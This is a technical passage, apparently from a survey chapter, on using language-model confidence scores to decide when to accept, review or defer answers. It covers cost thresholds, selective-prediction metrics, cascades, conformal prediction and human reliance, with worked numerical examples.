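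Yeh and colleagues use these distributions to rewrite overconfident or underconfident answers. They first estimate how confident the original answer would sound to readers. They then use Platt scaling, fitted to answers already marked right or wrong, to correct the distribution's mean while keeping its concentration the same. Finally, the system finds hedging phrases whose distribution is close to the corrected one and asks a language model to rewrite the answer with them. Across three question sets and five models, this improved calibration by up to 58% on the kind of questions used to fit the correction.

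The "readers" in these experiments were language models. Their readings may differ from people's and may agree with each other more than people's do.

The researchers also introduce a measure called Faithfulness Divergence. It adds the outcome to the Beta distribution as one more piece of evidence, measures how far the distribution moves, and multiplies the result by the concentration. When the concentration is high and the mean is $\mu$, this is approximately

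$$\frac{1-\mu}{2\mu} \;\text{ if right}, \qquad \frac{\mu}{2(1-\mu)} \;\text{ if wrong}$$

The measure penalises confident mistakes heavily, but it is not a proper scoring rule. For answers that are right 90% of the time, the average penalty is about 0.50 if readers take the wording to mean 90% confidence, but about 0.30 if they take it to mean 75%. A developer who chose wording by this measure alone would therefore make well-founded answers sound too doubtful.

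## Deciding when to rely on an answer

Someone who has an answer and a confidence score can accept the answer, check it, or pass the question to a person or another model. The best choice depends on the chance that the answer is right, how bad an error would be, how much time or money a check would take, and how often the person or other model is right. For some decisions, it also depends on how uncertain the estimated chance of a right answer is.

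### A threshold based on costs

Suppose that acting on a wrong answer costs 4, and that a human review costs 1 and always finds the right answer. If an answer has chance $p$ of being right, accepting it has an expected cost of $4(1-p)$. Accepting is therefore at least as cheap as reviewing when

$$4(1-p) \le 1, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p \ge 0.75$$

If an error costs $E$ and a review costs $R$, the confidence threshold for accepting an answer is $1 - R/E$. C. K. Chow published this rule in 1970. In the ten-answer example, the rule accepts the five answers with confidence 0.9 and sends the five with confidence 0.6 to review.

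| Policy | Errors accepted | Reviews | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept only the 0.9 answers | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| Review everything | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Accept everything | 3 | 0 | 12 |

The model's 0.9 should have been 0.8, but correcting it would not change the decision, because both numbers are above the threshold of 0.75. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that applying Chow's rule requires knowing only which side of the threshold the probability is on, not its exact value. Miscalibration does harm when it moves an answer across the threshold. If a review cost 0.6, the threshold would be 0.85. A user who relied on the 0.9 would accept those five answers, and the error would cost 4, while reviewing them would cost 3.

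A user can also move the cut-off to allow for miscalibration. Suppose a two-class model is overconfident throughout, and a temperature of 1.585 would correct it. An answer with a reported confidence of 0.80 then has only a 0.71 chance of being right, and accepting it carries an expected loss of 1.18. The true chance reaches 0.75 at a reported confidence of 0.85, so the cut-off should be 0.85.

*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that nobody knows the exact probabilities that Chow's rule assumes. The alternative is to try different cut-offs on answers already marked right or wrong and keep the one with the lowest total cost, as in the table. The confidence scores must rank the answers well but need not be calibrated. This method also requires enough marked answers. If one more of the answers with 0.9 confidence had been wrong, accepting them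 would have brought the total cost to 13, which is more than the cost of reviewing everything.

A confidence cut-off is meant to catch ambiguous inputs. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) distinguish these from novel inputs, which are unlike the training data. A network can assign very high confidence to a novel input, so a system that may receive such inputs needs a separate check for them.

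### Coverage and selective risk

Costs are often unknown or differ between users, so researchers measure how a model performs at every possible cut-off. They call this setting selective prediction. Coverage is the share of questions the model answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. For a cut-off $\tau$,

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[c_i \ge \tau], \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\sum_i (1-y_i)\,\mathbf{1}[c_i \ge \tau]}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[c_i \ge \tau]}$$

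where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The risk-coverage curve plots one against the other. The ten answers give two points on it. Accepting only the 0.9 answers gives a coverage of 0.5 and a risk of 1/5, or 0.2, and accepting everything gives a coverage of 1 and a risk of 0.3. To reach a coverage between these points, the user has to choose at random among the answers at 0.6. A coverage of 0.75 then has an expected risk of about 0.27.

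The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. Some studies subtract the area that a perfect ranking would have and call the result the excess area. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) criticise both measures in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* and propose a third, AUGRC. The table gives all three for a model with seven right answers out of ten.

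| Confidence given | AURC | Excess area | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 0.9 or 0.6 | 0.231 | 0.180 | 0.125 |
| 0.7 for every answer | 0.300 | 0.250 | 0.150 |
| Every right answer above every wrong one | 0.050 | 0 | 0.045 |

The main criticism of AURC is that it gives too much weight to the most confident errors. At low coverage the model answers few questions, so one error makes the risk very high. With ten answers, moving an error from first to second place in the confidence ranking lowers AURC by 0.100, while moving one from ninth to tenth lowers it by only 0.011.

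The excess area still depends on accuracy, although subtracting the ideal area was meant to remove that effect. For a model with accuracy $a$ whose confidence carries no information, the excess area is $-a\ln a$. This is 0.25 at an accuracy of 0.7 and 0.09 at an accuracy of 0.9, although both models rank their answers equally badly. *To Predict or Not to Predict?* (2026) describes a remedy, which is to rescale the area so that random and ideal rankings mark the two ends of the scale.

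AUGRC replaces selective risk with the share of all questions that the model both answers and gets wrong. Moving an error down one place among ten answers then always lowers the area by 0.01. The area is the average share of undetected errors, which is 12.5% for the original model. When Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six datasets, using AUGRC substantially changed the ranking of the scores on five.

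*One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), a study of rare diseases, uses a formula that connects AUGRC to accuracy and AUROC:

$$\text{AUGRC} = a(1-a)(1-\text{AUROC}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

For the ten answers, this gives 0.21 × 0.381 + 0.045 = 0.125. Two confidence scores for the same model have the same $a$, so AUGRC and AUROC rank them in the same order. AUGRC is therefore more useful for comparing models of different accuracy.

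When the acceptable risk is already known, *SIEVES* (2026), which studies questions about images, recommends measuring coverage at that risk. An average over all cut-offs is then unnecessary. The ten-answer model can answer half the questions if the risk limit is 0.2, but none if it is 0.1. The cut-off must also work on new questions. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) measures this by the average difference between the target risk and the actual risk.

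### Why real selectors fall short of an ideal one

An ideal selector would accept every right answer before any wrong one. If the model's accuracy is $a$, the accuracy of the accepted answers would be 1 up to a coverage of $c = a$ and $a/c$ beyond that. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) studies the gap between this ideal and real selectors. For the ten answers, at a coverage of 0.5, the ideal accuracy is 1 and the actual accuracy is 0.8, so the gap is 0.2.

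Rabanser and Papernot find that the gap can come from five sources: partly random outcomes, a model too simple for the task, confidence scores that rank the answers badly, chance variation from a small test sample, and practical problems such as imperfect training and changes in the data.

Whether a better confidence score can close the gap between a model's accuracy and that of a perfect ranking depends on what causes the gap. A model that has a confidence of 0.7 on every answer and an accuracy of 70% would still average 70% at half coverage, where a perfect ranking would reach 100%, a gap of 0.3. If each answer really has a 0.7 chance of being right, the gap comes entirely from randomness, and no score could rank the answers better. If 70% of the answers are certain to be right and the others certain to be wrong, a better score could close the gap.

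Recalibration does little to improve the ranking. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling lowered the ECE of three kinds of network but left the gap almost unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap the most. Similarly, in a test on virus particles by Das and colleagues, calibration raised accuracy only from 83.2% to 83.5%, while setting aside the least reliable 34.5% of samples caught 72.5% of the errors. If human reviewers got all of those samples right, reviewing them would be worthwhile whenever an error cost more than about 2.8 reviews.

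To see whether a classifier's answers could be ranked better, Rabanser and Papernot trained a second network to predict the classifier's errors from its internal features. On CIFAR-10, the second network learned little beyond what the classifier's confidence already showed. On CIFAR-100 and a set of car photographs, it learned much more, unless the classifier was an ensemble. A developer can run the same check before deciding whether to develop a new confidence score.

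Rabanser and Papernot also tested two sizes of the language model Gemma 3 and concluded that greater capacity reduces the gap. On the exam questions of MMLU, the excess area fell from 0.107 for the smaller model to 0.082 for the larger one. But accuracy rose from 59.6% to 74.5%, which lowers the excess area by itself. As a share of the excess area of a random ranking, the results are 35% for the smaller model and 37% for the larger one on MMLU, and 35% for both on a set of science questions, so the larger model's confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones any better.

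The gap between the networks' accuracy and the ideal at each level of coverage widened on corrupted photographs and on tissue images from a different hospital. Withholding the least confident answers therefore gave less protection when errors were more common.

Selective prediction can also be abused. Rabanser's doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, shows that an organisation could make a model artificially unsure about certain people to deny them service, while keeping the model's overall accuracy high. The model would be right about those people more often than its confidence implies, so the thesis proposes calibration audits as part of the defence.

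### Handing a question to someone else

Chow's rule becomes less simple when the reviewer can also be wrong. If the reviewer is right with chance $q$, handing over a question costs $1 + 4(1-q)$ on average, and this is cheaper than accepting the model's answer when

$$q - p > 0.25$$

*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) proves the general version for two models. The best rule is to pass a question to the second model only if that model's chance of being right exceeds the first model's by more than the penalty for using it. A perfect reviewer is always right ($q = 1$), so the threshold is again 0.75.

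In the ten-answer example, the answers with confidence 0.6 should no longer go to review if the reviewer is right on only 80% of such questions, because the average loss would be 1.8 for reviewing one and 1.6 for accepting it.

Jitkrittum and colleagues show that the first model's confidence is enough to decide which questions to hand over to a second model if the second model is equally accurate on all of them. Relying on confidence alone can fail badly if the second model is a specialist or if some questions have no predictable answer. The table gives made-up examples.

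| Question | First model right | Second model right | Gain from handing over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable for both | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Outside the specialist's field | 0.60 | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| In the specialist's field | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.29 |

A cut-off on confidence would hand over the first two questions before the third, although only the third is worth handing over. In such cases, Jitkrittum and colleagues got better results by training a small model to estimate the gain from handing over a question. This approach also helped when the data had changed since training.

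Learning to defer applies the same idea to a human expert and can also change the model itself. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) argues that a classifier cannot adapt to the expert's strengths and weaknesses if the developer trains it alone, estimates the expert's accuracy separately and then compares the two. Suppose a doctor diagnoses adults almost perfectly but often misdiagnoses children. A small classifier trained alone would be fitted to all patients. If it were trained together with the rule for deferring to the doctor, it could be less accurate on adults, whom the doctor will see anyway, and more accurate on children.

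With several experts, the system also has to choose whom to ask, as *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) notes in its review of this work. The paper itself is about experts who can become congested, where a queue raises the cost of each review. If that cost rises from 1 to 2, the threshold with a perfect reviewer falls from 0.75 to 0.5, and accepting all ten answers in the example becomes the policy with the lowest cost.

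### Cascades of language models

A cascade sends each question to a cheap model first and passes it to a more expensive one if the first model's confidence is low. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) tested cascades for scoring students' work, each with a small and a large model from the same company. Compared with always using the large model, the cascade cut costs by 76% for Claude, 49% for GPT and 81% for Gemini. The Gemini cascade agreed less well with the reference scores than its large model did, by 0.026 on the kappa scale, on which 1 is perfect agreement. The paper attributes this to the small Gemini model's poor calibration. But the researchers tried confidence cut-offs from 0.01 to 0.99, which could have compensated for confidence that was merely too high, so a more likely cause is that the model's confidence did not reliably rank correct answers above wrong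 ones.

Other signals can replace the confidence score. *Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades* (2025) describes a method that sends each question to several small models and calls a large one if their answers differ in meaning. The method matched or exceeded the large model's quality with 40% of the computation. *Conformal Cascade* (2026) describes one that sends a question to the next model when more than one answer remains plausible under a statistical test.

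Passing more cases to other models can lower accuracy. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), the most accurate judge assessed each case first and passed its least confident cases to the other judges. For three types of hallucination, accuracy was highest when it passed on 20% to 30% of cases, and higher rates eventually lowered it. For another type, every rate above zero lowered accuracy.

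Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, derives a formula for how much a confidence score contributes. Let the cheap model have accuracy $a_1$ and the expensive one $a_2$. Let $A_1$ be the AUROC of the cheap model's confidence for predicting its own right answers, and $A_2$ the AUROC of the same confidence for predicting the expensive model's right answers. Compared with passing on the same number of questions at random, the average gain in accuracy is

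$$a_1(1-a_1)\left(A_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) - a_2(1-a_2)\left(A_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Suppose the cheap model's accuracy is 0.6, the expensive model's is 0.8, and $A_1$ is 0.8. If the cheap model's confidence is unrelated to whether the expensive model answers correctly, $A_2$ is 0.5 and the gain is 0.072. If both models tend to get the same questions wrong, $A_2$ might also be 0.8, and the gain falls to 0.024. The confidence score identifies the cheap model's errors equally well in both cases, but in the second the expensive model often fails on those questions too.

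Bouchard tested cascades built from eight models, including Llama 3.1-8B and GPT-4o, on five sets of questions. Two-model cascades were 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model at the same budget. Allowing more than two models did not improve average accuracy in 118 of 135 comparisons and never added more than 0.43 points. In simulations with very good confidence scores, a third model helped on four of the five sets, but the benefit disappeared when the scores also reflected difficulty that the models shared.

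The same experiments compared two ways of training a small model to decide which questions to pass on. One predicts whether the current model is right, and the other predicts how much the next model would improve on it. When the small model was given the text of the question and answer, predicting the improvement raised the cascade's gain on programming problems from 4.7 to 7.3 points. It did better on four of the five sets and about equally well on the fifth. On two sets, however, the best untrained score based on token probabilities beat both methods.

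### When the spread of a distribution changes the decision

So far, each decision has used a single chance of being right. The earlier track records of 8 and 998 answers gave the distributions Beta(8, 2) and Beta(800, 200), which have the same mean, 0.8, but very different spreads. An argument that they call for the same decision has four premises:

1. The mean of the distribution is the user's best estimate of the chance that the answer is right.
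2. The user must decide now, without gathering more evidence.
3. Each error costs 4 and each review costs 1, whatever else happens.
4. The user wants the lowest expected cost.

The expected cost of accepting an answer is then

$$\mathbb{E}[4(1-p)] = 4(1-\mathbb{E}[p]) = 0.8$$

for both distributions. A review costs 1, so the user should accept the answer in both cases. Kyburg (2013), in *Higher Order Probabilities*, gives the general proof. One can average over the possible probabilities first and the outcomes second, or the other way round, and the total is the same, so only the average probability matters. Pearl (2013), in *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?*, adds that for a single bet, nobody could tell from a rational person's behaviour which of the two distributions she had in mind.

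With the short record, there is a 30% chance that the model's reliability is below 0.75, in which case a review would have been cheaper. The calculation already includes those cases, and the savings in the other 70% outweigh the added cost.

If the mean is wrong, the spread may help to find errors. Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki, for example, withhold the answers whose Dirichlet distributions have the highest variance. But variance depends on both the mean and the amount of evidence. With two classes, an answer with a mean of 0.7 and parameters that total 100 has a variance of 0.002, while one with a mean of 0.9 and a total of 10 has a variance of 0.008. A rule based on variance would accept the first answer before the second, although the first is three times as likely to be wrong if the means are accurate. In that case, ranking by the mean is better for a single decision with fixed penalties.

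**If the user can test the model first**, the spread shows how much there is to learn. Pearl interprets the spread as how far further evidence would move a belief. In his example, a patient has a 10% chance of stomach cancer, based on the clinic's usual rate. A doctor may want to ask more questions before ordering an invasive examination, but may order it at the same 10% once no further question would change the estimate much.

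*Rationalising data collection for supporting decision making in building energy systems* (2024) defines the value of information as the increase in expected benefit from having that information when making a decision. With Beta(8, 2), a wrong answer to one test question would lower the mean to 8/11, or 0.727, and the user would switch to reviewing. A wrong answer has probability 0.2, and switching would save 4 × 3/11 − 1 = 0.091 on each later question, so the test is worth about 0.018 per later question. The table assumes that each test question costs 1.

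| Test questions | Expected saving per later question | Later questions needed to repay the test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.018 | 55 |
| 10 | 0.067 | 149 |
| Enough to know the reliability exactly | 0.120 | – |

For 1,000 later questions, a pilot of ten would save about 67 and cost 10. With a Beta(800, 200) prior, the same pilot would be worthless, because the mean would fall below 0.75 only after 67 wrong answers in a row. *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (2019) similarly finds that a small piece of information about a risk has no value to someone who has decided not to buy insurance and would still not buy any after learning it.

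When the same model answers thousands of questions, its errors are correlated because they all depend on the same unknown reliability. Over 10,000 accepted answers, the expected number of errors is 2,000 under both Beta(8, 2) and Beta(800, 200), but the standard deviation is about 1,200 under the first and about 130 under the second. This difference in spread alone does not change the decision. If each error carries a loss of 4, accepting all the answers has an expected loss of 8,000 in both cases, compared with 10,000 for reviewing them.

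The decision can change if many errors together cost more than the same errors would separately. Suppose a company would lose a contract worth 15,000 if the model made more than 3,000 errors. With the short record, the chance of this is about 20%, which adds about 2,900 to the expected cost of accepting the answers and makes reviewing them cheaper. With the long record, the chance is negligible, and the company should accept the answers. A thousand different models with equally short records would not carry the same risk, because higher-than-expected error rates in some would largely be offset by lower-than-expected rates in others.

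If the user must guard against the worst case, a wide distribution counts against the model. Many people prefer known risks to unknown ones, as Daniel Ellsberg argued in 1961 with bets on coloured balls. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler later developed a rule that fits this preference, in which the user chooses the act with the best expected result under the least favourable of the plausible probabilities. If the user takes the 5th percentile as the least favourable value, the reliability is 0.57 for Beta(8, 2) and 0.78 for Beta(800, 200), so only the model with the long record passes the threshold of 0.75.

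Reviewing the answers of the model with the short record costs 0.2 more per question, on average, than accepting them. A company that can absorb its losses has little reason to review them, while a hospital that must keep errors below a limit may have to. The model's wide distribution makes it unattractive to the hospital but can make it worth testing for the company, because a pilot could show that its accuracy is far above or below 0.8. With only eight answers on record, the 5th percentile also depends heavily on the uniform prior, so the hospital may prefer a method that guarantees an error limit without using a prior.

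## Prediction sets and error limits with statistical guarantees

Conformal prediction limits errors without needing accurate confidence scores or a prior. It returns a set of possible answers that contains the true one at a rate the user chooses in advance, such as 90%. Related methods limit other error rates, including the rate among the answers a model gives. These guarantees apply to averages over many cases and hold only while new cases resemble the old ones.

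### The split method

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most widely used version, split conformal prediction. It needs a trained model and some held-out cases with known answers. With 99 held-out cases and an error rate of 10%, the steps are:

1. For each held-out case, subtract the probability that the model gave the true answer from 1. A high score means that the model was badly wrong.
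2. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off.
3. For a new case, score every possible answer in the same way and return all those at or below the cut-off.

If the 90th smallest score is 0.85, the set includes every class with a probability of at least 0.15. For a photograph with probabilities of 0.7 for fox, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for cat, the set is fox and dog. If fox had a probability of 0.9, the set would contain only fox.

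For $n$ held-out cases and an error rate of $\alpha$, the cut-off is the $k$-th smallest score, where $k$ is $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$ rounded up. With eight cases and an error rate of 10%, $k$ is 9, but there are only eight scores, so the method has to return every class every time.

### Why the quality of the model does not matter

The guarantee requires the held-out cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Cases drawn at random from one population meet this condition, but it may fail when the held-out cases come from January and the new ones from July.

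The score of the new case's true answer and the 99 held-out scores make 100 scores in total. If the cases are exchangeable and no scores are tied, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The set contains the true answer exactly when that rank is 90 or lower, which has a probability of 90/100.

This argument holds for a model of any quality, provided the model did not train on the held-out cases. But a poor model returns larger sets. If its scores for 1,000 classes were random noise, each set would contain about 900 classes.

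The method also works on language models. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) used 200 cases to test prediction sets based on GPT-5.5's own scores. The sets contained the true answer 96.3%, 90.7% and 81.6% of the time, for targets of 95%, 90% and 80%.

### An average over cases

The 90% is an average over new cases and over all the sets of 99 held-out cases the user might have drawn. For the 99 cases actually drawn, the long-run set coverage is a little higher or lower. Angelopoulos and Bates give its distribution, which here is Beta(90, 10), with a standard deviation of 0.03 and about a 6% chance of set coverage below 0.85. They suggest using about 1,000 held-out cases, which typically keeps set coverage between 0.88 and 0.92.

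Like calibration, set coverage is an average, so it can hide poor results for a minority. Suppose a diagnostic system returns these sets:

| Patients | Number | Sets with the true diagnosis | Set coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 900 | 840 | 93.3% |
| Children | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The system meets its 90% target, although four in ten of the children's sets miss the true diagnosis.

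Small sets can mislead in the same way. If half the sets contain a single diagnosis, which is right 82% of the time, and the other half, which are larger, contain the true diagnosis 98% of the time, overall coverage is again 90%. A doctor who took each single diagnosis to be 90% certain would be overconfident. Angelopoulos and Bates therefore recommend measuring coverage separately for each group of patients and each size of set.

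If the groups are known in advance, calculating a separate cut-off for each guarantees 90% for children as well as for adults, but each group needs enough held-out cases of its own. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes the same problem in language models that may decline to answer, where a single cut-off can leave hard questions with far more than their share of the errors.

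No method can extend the guarantee to every individual patient without further assumptions. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, recount a proof of this for numerical predictions, such as a change in blood pressure. If inputs vary continuously, a method with such a guarantee would have to return ranges of infinite average length. A patient's exact combination of age and symptoms may never have occurred before, and without assumptions, outcomes for that combination could differ sharply from those for similar patients.

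Barber and colleagues also considered a weaker guarantee that holds for every possible group containing at least 10% of the patients. One crude solution is to cut the overall error rate from 10% to 1%. Even if all the errors fell in one such group, its error rate would be at most 10%. This kind of solution makes the ranges much wider, but they proved that no method can do substantially better. Useful guarantees are possible for a limited collection of groups chosen in advance.

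### A limit on the error rate of accepted answers

A doctor can consider several diagnoses, but an automated system often has to act on one answer or none. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, choose a confidence cut-off that keeps selective risk below a limit with high probability. They start with labelled cases and, for a possible cut-off, count the accepted answers $m$ and the wrong ones among them $k$. The upper bound $b$ on the true error rate is the solution of

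$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{m}{j}\,b^j(1-b)^{m-j} = \delta$$

The bound $b$ is the true error rate at which the probability of seeing $k$ errors or fewer would be only $\delta$. With $\delta = 0.05$ and 100 accepted answers, the bound is 3% if none are wrong and 6.2% if two are. In the ten-answer example, one of the five answers with confidence 0.9 was wrong, which gives a bound of 66%.

Trying many cut-offs makes it more likely that one will pass by luck, so the method tries only a few and divides $\delta$ among them.

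Geifman and El-Yaniv applied this to a network that misclassified about 6.5% of CIFAR-10 photographs. They used about 5,000 photographs to choose the cut-offs and another 5,000 to test them, with $\delta = 0.001$.

| Error limit | Error rate in the test | Share answered |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.92% | 78.6% |
| 2% | 1.49% | 84.7% |
| 5% | 4.86% | 96.0% |

Each row corresponds to a point on the risk-coverage curve, with a guarantee added. On ImageNet, the network could answer almost 60% of the time with a guaranteed error rate of 2%, but an answer counted as right if the true class was among its top five guesses.

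### Conformal risk control

Some errors are a matter of degree. A model that outlines a tumour on a scan may miss 5% of it or 50%. Conformal risk control limits the average of any such loss, provided the loss has a maximum $B$ and never rises as the outline or set grows. The user makes the outlines just large enough that the average loss on the $n$ held-out cases is at most

$$\alpha - \frac{B-\alpha}{n}$$

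and the expected loss on a new case is then at most $\alpha$.

*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) shows that conformal prediction is the special case in which the loss is 1 if the set misses the true answer and 0 otherwise. With 99 cases and $\alpha = 0.1$, the formula gives 0.1 − 0.9/99 = 9/99, so the sets may miss at most nine of the 99 true answers. The cut-off is therefore again the 90th smallest score.

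Conformal risk control can also limit how often a system answers wrongly, if "I don't know" counts as no loss. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) distinguishes this from limiting the error rate among the answers given. If a system answers 200 of 1,000 questions and gets 80 wrong, the errors make up 8% of all questions but 40% of the answers. A user who sees only the answers would care about the 40%. This rate can rise or fall as the system answers more questions, so conformal risk control does not apply to it directly. Limiting it requires testing each cut-off, as in Geifman and El-Yaniv's method.

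### Removing claims from long answers

A long answer can be partly right, so Mohri and Hashimoto proposed in 2024 to remove its doubtful claims. In the procedure described by Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, one model splits each held-out answer into claims, and another scores how likely each claim is to be true. Each answer's cut-off is the score of its highest-scoring false claim, since removing every claim scoring at or below it leaves only true claims. With 99 held-out answers and a 10% error rate, the method applies the 90th smallest cut-off to new answers. At least 90% of them should then contain no false claims.

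Filtering claims by score also removes true information. If one false claim in a biography has a score of 0.9, a cut-off high enough to remove it also removes every true claim with a lower score. An empty answer counts as fully factual because it contains nothing false. Chen and colleagues found that answers often became empty or uninformative when the required level of factuality was high. They recommend also reporting how many answers still contain any claims and how many still contain enough to answer the question.

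### How many answers a guarantee costs

A model that is wrong too often has to withhold answers, however good its confidence score is. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the minimum. Let $\mu$ be the error rate when the model answers everything, $\alpha$ the limit and $w$ the share it withholds. The accepted answers can contribute at most $\alpha(1-w)$ errors and the withheld ones at most $w$, so

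$$\mu \le \alpha(1-w) + w, \qquad \text{or} \qquad w \ge \frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

For the ten-answer model, which is wrong 30% of the time, a 10% limit means withholding at least 22% of answers.

Real systems withhold far more answers than the minimum given by Kotte's formula. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, tested seven open language models, using semantic entropy as the score and the same kind of bound as Geifman and El-Yaniv. They randomly split each set of questions in half 100 times, using one half to choose the cut-off and the other to test it. The table shows results for four of the models on trivia questions, alongside the minimum from Kotte's formula.

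| Model | Error rate if it answers everything | Withheld at a 10% limit | Withheld at a 5% limit | Minimum at a 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 8.8% | 0.1% | 37.9% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% | 6.3% | 28.4% | 6.8% |
| Vicuna 13B | 11.6% | 10.9% | 43.3% | 6.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 16.3% | 48.3% | 76.2% | 11.9% |

The actual error rates were below the limits, at 3.7% to 4.2% for the 5% limit. Qwen2.5 14B made fewer errors than Llama overall but had to withhold more answers at the 5% limit, probably because its semantic entropy was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. For Qwen2.5 3B, no cut-off passed in 34 of the 100 trials, so the 76.2% is an average over the other 66.

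Dong and Shinnou divide $\delta$ among a fixed list of cut-offs in their proof, but in their experiments they tried every observed score as a cut-off without dividing $\delta$. The strict guarantee therefore does not cover the experimental results.

The limit also has to be provable from the held-out data, which can mean withholding more answers than the limit itself requires. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) studies a medical system that samples eight answers to each question and searches for evidence if they differ. On one set of exam questions, all eight initial answers agreed on 746 questions, and 100 of those unanimous answers (13.4%) were wrong. On a set of expert-level questions, 79% of unanimous initial answers were wrong. The system cannot rank these answers by agreement, because all of them are unanimous.

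Wang and colleagues also ranked the unanimous questions by whether the eight explanations supported one another and whether the model changed its answer when shown evidence against it. The model changed 14.0% to 26.5% of its wrong answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of its right ones. With an error limit of 15%, the resulting rule answered 55% of the unanimous questions with an error rate of 9.0%.

Answering all the questions would have met the 15% limit, since only 13.4% of the answers were wrong. The rule withheld 45% of the answers largely because the held-out sample was too small to prove that the true error rate was below 15%. With more held-out questions from the same source, the rule answered about nine in ten questions.

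### Guarantees depend on the labels

A guaranteed error rate counts only the errors that are labeled as wrong. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, studied models that turn questions into database queries. Developers usually label a query as correct if it returns the same result as a reference query on one database, but two queries with different meanings can return the same result by chance.

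Using these labels, Liu and colleagues set a 10% limit on the share of questions answered wrongly. Two database experts judged the answers of two models and found that 20.0% and 17.2% of the questions had been answered wrongly. A stricter automatic check on several databases did not solve the problem. The experts judged 17.7% and 15.1% of the answers that passed this check to be wrong, and they judged most of the answers that failed it not to be wrong.

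### When the data change

Exchangeability fails when the data change between calibration and use. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a system for reading scans whose held-out cases are half infants and half adults, although 95% of real patients are adults. Suppose the prediction sets contain the true label for 98% of infants and 82% of adults. Coverage is then 90% on the held-out cases but 82.8% on real patients.

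Weighted conformal prediction corrects for this by weighting each held-out case by its group's current share of cases divided by that group's share of the held-out data. Infants have a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 and adults 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. The method then chooses the cut-off from the weighted scores. This restores the 90% average coverage if the weights are correct and the relationship between scans and diagnoses has not changed. But 100 held-out cases now provide about as much information as 55 equally weighted ones, so coverage varies more from one held-out sample to another.

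If the data change gradually in an unknown way, the user can give recent cases more weight, much as Jøsang and Ismail's forgetting factor does for feedback on sellers. For example, each case might get 1% less weight than the one after it. How much the guarantee then weakens depends on how different the older cases are and how much weight they still have.

Online methods adjust the cut-off after every outcome, like the online corrections to confidence. For sets with a 10% error rate, a simple version raises the cut-off by 0.009 when a set misses the true answer and lowers it by 0.001 when the set contains it. One miss therefore offsets nine correct sets, which keeps the long-run miss rate near 10% even if the data change, as long as the cut-off stays within its range. The guarantee applies to the average over time, so a sudden change can still be followed by a run of misses.

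For systems that can decline to answer, *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) uses a running total to track errors. With a 10% error limit, a wrong answer adds 0.9, a right answer subtracts 0.1, and "I don't know" adds nothing. Whenever the total is zero or less, at most 10% of the answers given so far are wrong.

Kotte chose cut-offs on one dataset and tested them on another, in cases where the model's error rate was above the limit. Fixed cut-offs exceeded the limit in 14 of 16 such transfers, and so did online ones at every step size tried. One reason is that the online rule targets wrong answers as a share of all questions. That share can stay at 10% while a much larger share of the answers given is wrong. The rule as printed also lowers the confidence cut-off after an error, which would make the system answer more questions. This may be a misprint, because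 the online method cut the rate of violations from 60% to 4% under gradual change.

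## Whether people rely on models in line with confidence

A person who sees a confidence score may ignore it, misread it or give it too much weight, whereas software applies a confidence cut-off exactly as its developer set it. In experiments, people respond to confidence, but they also respond to things that carry little information about accuracy, such as the length of an explanation. Even someone who responds sensibly to a calibrated score can make worse decisions than the available information would allow.

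### Measuring appropriate reliance

People rely on a model appropriately if they accept its right answers and reject its wrong ones. Experiments usually measure this by asking a person to answer a question alone, showing the model's answer, and then letting the person change the first answer. Suppose someone does this for 100 questions:

| Person's first answer | Model's answer | Questions | Final answers that are right |
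|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | 20 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 5 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 75 |

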